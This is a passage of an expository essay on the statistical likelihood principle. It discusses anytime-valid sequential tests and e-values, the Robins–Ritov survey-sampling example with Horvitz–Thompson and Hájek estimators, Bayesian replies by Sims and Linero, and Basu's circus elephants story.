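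Tests that obey the principle while controlling their error rate lose power. *Anytime Validity is Free* (Koning and van Meer, 2025) gives an example in which a researcher tests whether a normal mean is 0 when it is really 0.3, with at most 100 observations of variance 1. The standard one-sided test at the 5% level detects the difference 91% of the time. A test that stops when the likelihood ratio reaches 20 detects it 79% of the time, even though it uses the true value of 0.3 as the alternative. If the sequential test has to estimate the alternative as the data arrive, it detects the difference only 47% of the time.

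However, a sequential test can finish early. Polson and colleagues show that when the alternative is true, the average number of observations needed for the likelihood ratio to reach b is approximately log b divided by the average increase in its logarithm per observation, which here is (log 20)/0.045, or about 67. A researcher with no limit on the sample size would need fewer than 100 observations on average, although some experiments would take much longer.

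### Whether the protection is worth its price

A researcher who wrote down a plan to take 100 observations and followed it gains little from protection against other plans. Jiang and colleagues are "unapologetic" about violating the likelihood principle in such cases. Martin similarly asked in 2022 why an analyst who knows the stopping rule should accept a wider interval.

Highly conservative intervals are also harder to interpret. Bickel (2018), in *Coherent frequentism*, wants a 95% confidence level to represent approximately fair betting odds of 19 to 1, which he says rules out such intervals. In the running example with twelve fixed trials, when θ = 1/2, the averaging method's intervals contain it 99.4% of the time. Fair odds before the experiment would then be about 157 to 1, so odds of 19 to 1 would greatly understate the method's reliability for that value.

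The loss of efficiency is much easier to justify when nobody knows the stopping rule, because the standard interval's coverage is then unknown and could be far below 95%. Jiang and colleagues accept the loss in that situation. Martin thinks many published results have failed to replicate partly because researchers used fixed-sample methods even though they decided along the way when to stop.

Some researchers, such as those who run medical trials or who compare two versions of a website and check the results every day, also want the freedom to stop early. The wider interval is useful to them because it gives them that freedom.

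The protection seems worth the extra width in these cases, but not when a reliable protocol fixes the sample size. A researcher with such a protocol can still accept the likelihood principle as a claim about evidence. They could publish the likelihood function to show the evidence about θ, and the calibrated interval for readers who want a method with 95% coverage. They need the wider interval only if they insist that the interval itself must obey the principle.

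### Using prior knowledge to shorten the intervals

E-values can only be improved so much without further information, so Martin uses any reliable knowledge the researcher has, even if it is too vague to give a complete prior. For example, a researcher might be 95% sure that θ is greater than 7 but have no opinion about which values above 7 are more probable. Many priors fit this description. Martin increases the e-values against parameter values that are implausible given this knowledge, so that less data is needed to exclude them.

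Suppose we know, before the running example's data arrive, that there is at least a 95% chance that θ is below 1/2. We could multiply the e-value for every θ of 1/2 or more by 10.5, and halve the e-value for every smaller θ. The average multiplier is then at most

0.05 × 10.5 + 0.95 × 0.5 = 1

for every prior that fits what we know. Averaged over any such prior, the chance of wrongly excluding the true θ is still at most 5%, whatever the stopping rule. With a uniform Q, the 95% interval for three successes in twelve trials shrinks from 0.03–0.66 to 0.02–0.52. It depends on the data only through the likelihood, so it still obeys the likelihood principle.

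The guarantee is weaker than before, because it no longer holds for each θ separately. If θ is really 1/2, the theory guarantees only that a researcher who samples until the interval excludes 1/2 will succeed at most 52.5% of the time. Martin thinks this is the right standard, because people shouldn't doubt what they know. His general result includes the ordinary guarantee as the special case where the researcher knows nothing and has to allow for every possible prior.

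This is a good way to reduce the disadvantage if the knowledge is sound. A reader who doesn't share that knowledge should ask for the original e-values.

### Whether anytime validity can be free

Koning and van Meer argue that a test can protect against early stopping without losing power, as long as the researcher sets a maximum sample size N. They start with any valid test of N observations. After each observation, they report the probability that this test will reject the hypothesis, given the data so far and assuming the hypothesis is true.

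For example, suppose a researcher plans twelve trials and will reject θ = 1/2 if there are at most two successes. Before the first trial, the probability of rejection is 1.9% if θ = 1/2. If the first six trials all fail, the test will reject if the other six contain at most two successes, which has a probability of 22/64, so the reported value is now 34%. After the twelfth trial it will be either 0 or 1, as in the original test.

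If θ = 1/2, the expected change in this value from each new trial is zero, so its average is 1.9% no matter when the researcher stops. A researcher who has to stop after six failures can use the 34% as the significance level for a new test on fresh data, and the chance of a false rejection over the whole procedure will still be at most 1.9%.

The method keeps the full 91% power in Koning and van Meer's example with 100 observations, but the test generally can't reject outright before the end. In one of their simulated data sets, the value stays above 0.999 after observation 77, but it can't reach 1 until observation 100 because an extreme final observation could still change the result. A researcher who wants a definite rejection has to wait or run a further test.

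The method also violates the likelihood principle, because the reported value depends on the planned sample size N. Suppose two researchers have the same 50 normal observations, with variance 1 and an average of 0.3, and both test a mean of 0 against a positive mean at the 5% level. One planned 100 observations and the other 200. The reported value is 0.42 for the first and 0.25 for the second, although their likelihood functions are identical.

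Koning and van Meer also show that their construction yields the usual likelihood-ratio test in the limit of a very large N and a very small significance level. Their result therefore separates two guarantees that e-values provide together. A researcher can get protection against early stopping without losing power by committing to a maximum sample size, but making the result independent of that maximum requires giving up some power.

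## When the likelihood omits a known sampling probability

Keeping coverage while obeying the likelihood principle makes intervals wider. Obeying the principle can have another drawback when researchers know how likely they were to observe each outcome. Those probabilities can make a hard estimation problem easy, but they drop out of the likelihood.

James Robins and Ya'acov Ritov published the standard example in 1997. Robins and Wasserman (2012), in *Robins and Wasserman Respond to a Nobel Prize Winner*, describe a simpler version. A researcher takes a random sample of n people and records a long list of characteristics, X, for each of them. There might be 1,000 people and 100,000 characteristics. The researcher wants to know how common some further property is in the population. Let Y be 1 for people who have it and 0 for everyone else. Measuring Y is expensive, so the researcher tosses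 a biased coin for each person and measures Y only if the coin lands heads. The probability of heads is π(X), which the researcher chooses. It can depend on the characteristics in any way, as long as it never falls below some positive number δ. (Here π is a sampling probability, not a prior.)

The unknown parameter is now a function, θ(x), the probability that Y is 1 for someone with characteristics x. The researcher wants to estimate ψ, the average of θ(x) over the population, and already knows how common each combination of characteristics is.

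*Nonparametric identification is not enough, but randomized controlled trials are* (2021) applies the example to medical trials. Researchers see how a patient responds to a treatment only if the patient receives it. In a randomised trial, they know the probability that a patient receives a given treatment because they assigned the treatments.

### How the probabilities drop out

A person with a measured outcome contributes π(X)θ(X) to the likelihood if Y is 1, and π(X)(1−θ(X)) if Y is 0. Anyone else contributes 1−π(X). The likelihood for the whole sample is therefore

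L(θ) = (a product of π's and 1−π's) × (a product of θ(X) for each measured 1 and 1−θ(X) for each measured 0)

The first product doesn't contain θ, so it is a constant. If two surveys use different sampling probabilities but measure the same people and get the same answers, their likelihoods are proportional. Under the likelihood principle, they therefore give the same evidence about θ, and so about ψ.

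This does no harm when there are only a few kinds of people. Suppose a sample of 10,000 is half old and half young, and 80% of the old and 20% of the young have the property, so ψ is 50%. The researcher measures Y for 90% of the old people and 10% of the young ones, and finds the property in 3,600 of 4,500 old people and 100 of 500 young ones. The overall proportion is 3,700 out of 5,000, or 74%, which is far too high. But we can estimate the rate in each age group and average the two, which gives 50%. This calculation doesn't use π, so it is compatible with the likelihood principle.

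It stops working when there are so many kinds of people that most kinds include no one who was measured. Twenty yes-or-no characteristics already give more than a million combinations.

### The Horvitz–Thompson estimator

The usual frequentist solution comes from survey sampling. Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson proposed in 1952 to weight each observed outcome by the inverse of its sampling probability. If R is 1 for people whose outcome the researcher measured and 0 for the rest, the estimate is

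ψ̂ = (1/n) × the sum of RY/π(X) over the whole sample

Someone who had a 10% chance of being measured counts ten times, to make up for similar people whose outcomes are missing. In the example with two age groups, the estimate is (3,600/0.9 + 100/0.1)/10,000 = 50%.

The estimator is unbiased for every θ. Given X, the coin toss is independent of Y, so the average of RY/π(X) is

π(X) × θ(X) / π(X) = θ(X)

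and the average of θ(X) over the population is ψ. The standard error is also easy to bound. The variance of RY/π(X) is at most the average of its square, which is

E[RY²/π(X)²] = E[Y²/π(X)] ≤ 1/δ

because Y is between 0 and 1 and π(X) is at least δ. The standard error of ψ̂, an average over n people, is therefore at most 1/√(nδ). With 10,000 people and δ = 0.1, this is 0.032, however many characteristics there are and however θ depends on them.

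Robins and Wasserman also give an interval with guaranteed coverage at every sample size. In this case, the 95% interval extends 0.136 on either side of the estimate.

### What Robins and Ritov proved

An estimator is uniformly consistent if, for any desired accuracy, a single sample size is large enough for every value of θ. The Horvitz–Thompson estimator has this property. With δ = 0.1, for example, 100,000 people are enough for a standard error of 0.01.

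Richardson and Rotnitzky (2014), in *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins*, state two results from the 1997 paper. If π is unknown and both π and θ can be very rough functions, no estimator of ψ is uniformly consistent. Even if π is known, an estimator that doesn't use it cannot be uniformly consistent for every possible π. The second result follows from the first because an estimator that ignores π gives the same answers whether or not π is known.

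Such an estimator can still work for particular sampling probabilities. If everyone has the same chance of being measured, the proportion among measured people is fine. For any single continuous θ, an estimator that ignores π can also approach the right answer as the sample grows. But no fixed sample size is enough for every continuous θ, and *On that example of Robins and Ritov* (2022) notes that the number of observations required can be exponentially large.

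*The Bayesian Analysis of Complex, High-Dimensional Models* (Ritov, Bickel and colleagues, 2012) gives a short proof with only one characteristic, a number x between 0 and 1. The proof divides that range into a billion equal cells, and each cell into two halves. In each cell, π is 3/4 in one half and 1/4 in the other, with the order set by a fair coin flip. The proof then compares two possibilities for θ. It could be 5/8 everywhere, so that ψ is 62.5%, or it could equal π(x) everywhere, so that ψ is 50%.

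Suppose the sample contains 1,600 people. Almost certainly, no two of them are in the same cell. The typical results are:

| | People | Measured | Measured with Y = 1, if θ is 5/8 everywhere | Measured with Y = 1, if θ equals π |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cells with π = 3/4 | 800 | 600 | 375 | 450 |
| Half-cells with π = 1/4 | 800 | 200 | 125 | 50 |
| Total | 1,600 | 800 | 500 | 500 |

Someone who doesn't know π can't tell which people belong in which row, so they see only the totals, which are the same in both cases. A larger sample doesn't help, because for any sample size we can make the cells small enough that people almost never share one.

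Someone who knows π can distinguish the two rows. The Horvitz–Thompson estimate is (375/0.75 + 125/0.25)/1,600 = 62.5% for the first row and (450/0.75 + 50/0.25)/1,600 = 50% for the second.

A method that obeys the likelihood principle has to give the same answer for the same data whatever π was. According to Richardson and Rotnitzky, Robins and Ritov concluded from this that no such method can be uniformly consistent in this problem. Such methods include maximum likelihood, and Bayesian estimation with a prior for θ that doesn't depend on π.

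### Sims's reply

The economist Christopher Sims argued that Bayesians have good answers to the example. One of his proposals, as Robins and Wasserman describe it, is to calculate Z = RY/π(X) for each person, throw away the original data, and do a Bayesian analysis of Z. The expected value of Z is ψ, so the result is close to the Horvitz–Thompson estimate.

Datta and Polson (2026) describe another of his proposals in *Inverse Probability Weighting*, which is to divide people into groups with similar values of π, estimate a success rate for each group, and average the rates, weighted by group size. In the last column of the table, the rates are 450/600 = 75% and 50/200 = 25%. The groups are equally large, so the estimate is 50%. This works because it only requires learning a function of a single number, π(X), which is much easier than learning a function of 100,000 characteristics.

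Robins and Wasserman agree that these methods give good estimates but call them "frequentist pursuit", meaning Bayesian analysis manipulated until it gives the frequentist answer. They ask why anyone would bother when the frequentist estimator is available. They also find it odd for a Bayesian to discard data. But Robins had suggested something similar in 2004 as a compromise between the two schools. According to Richardson and Rotnitzky, he proposed that a Bayesian decision maker should see only a chosen summary of X that depends on π.

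All these methods violate the likelihood principle, at least if the choice of π provides no evidence about θ. Two surveys with the same people and answers but different sampling probabilities would have different values of Z and different groups, so they would usually give different estimates.

*On that example of Robins and Ritov* defends a different Bayesian way to reach nearly the same estimate. The method starts with an independent prior for the average outcome of each kind of person and computes the posterior as usual. It uses the known sampling probabilities only afterwards, to link the posterior to the whole population by imagining further samples. The post argues that this is legitimate because a Bayesian always needs some outside information to connect a model's parameters to a real population.

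That seems reasonable as statistics, but the result isn't the posterior mean of ψ. With that prior, the posterior mean would stay close to its prior value, because most kinds of people have no measured members. The final estimate also depends on π, so it violates the likelihood principle. Other recent methods also adjust the posterior after computing it. For example, *Robust Semiparametric Inference for Bayesian Additive Regression Trees* (2025) adds a correction to each posterior draw when some outcomes are missing.

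### Whether π is evidence about θ

A Bayesian could instead choose a prior for θ that depends on π. This can be compatible with the likelihood principle if the choice of π is evidence about θ, like the technician's choice of sampling plan. For example, the survey's designer might have given higher sampling probabilities to people who seemed likely to have the property.

But often π seems to have nothing to do with θ. Ritov and colleagues imagine a university that uses everything it knows about its students to design a survey of their academic interests. A statistician wants to use the same sample to estimate how many students are firstborn. Learning the sampling probabilities would give the statistician no reason to change their opinion about who is firstborn.

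Robins and Ritov also argued that a Bayesian could ask the designer what they think about θ. After that, π would add no information, so an honest prior would not depend on it. Robins and Wasserman point out that this is true even if the Bayesian is sure that π and θ rise and fall together, for example because they already know that both increase with age.

Ritov and colleagues construct a prior that depends on π and reproduces the Horvitz–Thompson estimate. But however much data there is, the same prior gives wrong answers to other questions, such as how common the property is among people with a high sampling probability. Ritov (2025), in *From Thomas Bayes to Big Data*, concludes that such priors don't represent anyone's beliefs, because a belief about θ shouldn't change with the question we ask about it. He accepts that a Bayesian might honestly suspect a weak relationship between π and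 θ, but not one as strong as the Horvitz–Thompson weights require.

*In Nonparametric and High-Dimensional Models, Bayesian Ignorability is an Informative Prior* (Linero, 2021) argues that a prior independent of π isn't an honest expression of ignorance either. The difference between the average outcome of measured people and that of everyone is the selection bias:

selection bias = covariance of θ(X) and π(X) / average of π(X)

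The selection bias was 24 percentage points in the example with old and young people. Now suppose there are a million equally common kinds of people, with π spread evenly between 0.1 and 0.9. Someone whose prior treats each kind's θ as a separate random number between 0 and 1 expects the differences to cancel out. Before seeing any data, this person is 95% sure that the selection bias is below 0.03 percentage points. With only a hundred kinds of people, the figure is 2.6 points. As Linero says, measuring more characteristics shouldn't make us more confident that there is no selection bias.

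Linero simulated studies of 200 people with 1,000 characteristics each, to estimate the effect of an exposure that depended on those characteristics. In two settings with a fixed amount of selection bias, the 95% intervals from independent priors contained the true effect 12% and 0% of the time. The intervals from a prior that left the amount of selection bias open contained the true effect 95% and 96% of the time. When there was no selection bias, the independent priors did better, with a typical error of 0.08 compared with 0.11 for the other prior.

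This is a convincing reply to the claim that an honest Bayesian must ignore π. People who are hard to reach often differ from others in ways nobody has recorded, so few of us would rule out in advance a relationship between π and the outcome.

The suspicion also doesn't have to be strong. If θ equals π in the 1,600-person example, typical data favour that function over a constant 5/8 by more than 10³⁴ to 1. A Bayesian who initially gave it odds of one in a million relative to the constant would end up practically certain of it. The likelihood therefore contains the relevant evidence, but only someone who knows π has a reason to consider this function among all the possible functions θ.

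### Smoothness and borrowing strength

Sims also noted that the example depends on allowing θ to be extremely rough. If similar people have similar probabilities, we can estimate missing outcomes from those measured in similar people. Ritov and colleagues agree that if θ follows a smooth model with a few parameters, a Bayesian estimate is more precise than the Horvitz–Thompson one.

Robins and Wasserman reply that this doesn't help when there are many characteristics, because hardly anyone has a close neighbour in the sample. To learn about one person from another, we would have to assume that θ is very smooth, and the estimate could be badly biased if that were wrong. Assuming smoothness removes the problem when we have good reason to believe it, such as when only a few known characteristics matter. But 1,000 people are far too few to check the assumption across 100,000 characteristics,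 and the Horvitz–Thompson estimator doesn't need it.

Another way to borrow strength is to assume that the different kinds of people are exchangeable, meaning that nothing we know distinguishes one kind's θ from another's. Datta and Polson examine an estimator of this type that Li proposed in 2010. With a flat prior on the overall average, it is

(measured people with Y = 1, plus 1) / (measured people, plus 2)

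This is nearly the plain proportion, and it obeys the likelihood principle. Datta and Polson compared it in simulations with the Horvitz–Thompson estimator and two variants. The Hájek estimator divides by the total of the weights instead of by n, and the binned version, based on a proposal by Ghosh, also groups people with similar sampling probabilities. Each simulated survey had 100 people of 1,000 possible kinds, with π ranging from 0.01 to 0.99. These are the typical errors (root mean squared errors), in percentage points:

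| Estimator | θ between 0.6 and 0.9 | θ between 0.1 and 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Li | 6.1 | 6.0 |
| Binned Hájek | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Hájek | 8.5 | 8.6 |
| Horvitz–Thompson | 17.6 | 10.8 |

Li's estimator performs much better in these simulations, but they generated θ independently of π, as its prior assumes. Datta and Polson then made θ partly dependent on π, with π between 0.1 and 0.9 and a true average of 50%. Li's estimates were too high, and the binned estimator was the most accurate. By their formula, Li's estimator converges to the true average plus the selection bias, which comes to 55.3% here.

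With 100 people, that bias of 5.3 points is smaller than the Horvitz–Thompson estimator's standard error of about 9.7 points. With 10,000 people, the standard error falls to about 1 point, but the bias is still 5.3. Ignoring π can therefore be sensible in a small survey but a bad choice in a large one.

### Basu's elephants

The Horvitz–Thompson estimator has serious faults of its own, such as giving estimates above 100%. If each person in a sample of ten has a 10% chance of being measured, and the two who are measured both have the property, the estimate is 200%.

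Basu made the best-known attack on the estimator with a story about a circus, which Datta and Polson retell. The owner wants to estimate the total weight of his 50 elephants by weighing Sambo, a typical one, and multiplying by 50. The circus statistician is appalled because this isn't random sampling, so they agree to choose Sambo with probability 99/100 and each of the other 49 elephants with probability 1/4900.

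Suppose that Sambo weighs 4 tonnes, which is also the average, so the true total is 200 tonnes. The draw selects Sambo, as expected. The Horvitz–Thompson estimate of the total is his weight divided by his probability of selection:

4 × 100/99 = 4.04 tonnes

So the estimate for the whole herd is barely more than Sambo's own weight. If the draw had selected Jumbo, the biggest elephant, and he weighed, say, 6 tonnes, the estimate would have been 6 × 4,900 = 29,400 tonnes.

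The estimator is still unbiased. It gives 4.04 tonnes 99% of the time and an average of 19,600 tonnes the other 1% of the time, so its expected value is 200 tonnes. But its standard error is nearly 2,000 tonnes, and every estimate it can give is absurdly far from the true total.

Jaroslav Hájek's response was to divide by the sum of the weights as well. The estimated total is then

50 × (weight/probability) / (1/probability) = 50 × weight

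The probability cancels, and the estimate is 200 tonnes if the draw selects Sambo and 300 if it selects Jumbo. In the Robins–Ritov example with δ = 0.1, selection probabilities can't be as low as 1/4900, so the Horvitz–Thompson estimates are much more stable.

Under the likelihood principle, Sambo's 99% chance of selection is irrelevant to estimating the herd's weight. That seems right if the statistician chose the probabilities without secret knowledge of the other elephants. But the likelihood alone can't justify the owner's estimate either. Every possible set of weights for the other 49 elephants gives the same likelihood, so the owner has to rely on the belief that Sambo is typical.

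### The estimator, the prior and the principle

Basu's story is a good argument against trusting an estimator merely because it is unbiased, but not against using sampling probabilities, which the Hájek estimator also uses in larger samples. The Robins–Ritov example shows that seemingly neutral priors can contain very strong assumptions when there are many parameters. It also proves that a method must use π to guarantee accuracy for every θ and every π, so anyone who wants that guarantee cannot treat the likelihood principle as a rule about methods.

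It is less clear that the example refutes the principle as a claim about evidence. Suppose θ equals π in the 1,600-person survey, and the researcher gets the results in the last column of the table. A second researcher gives everyone a 50% chance of being measured and, by coincidence, measures the same people and gets the same answers. The Horvitz–Thompson estimate is 50% for the first survey but 500/0.5/1,600 = 62.5% for the second.

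Suppose someone shows the second researcher how the first one had divided people into two groups. The groups are equally large, and their success rates are 75% and 25%. By chance, the second researcher's coin flips selected three times as many people from the first group as from the second. The sensible estimate is therefore 50% for this researcher too, in line with the likelihood principle, even though the two researchers used different sampling probabilities. The first researcher's advantage was knowing which of the countless ways of dividing people to look at.
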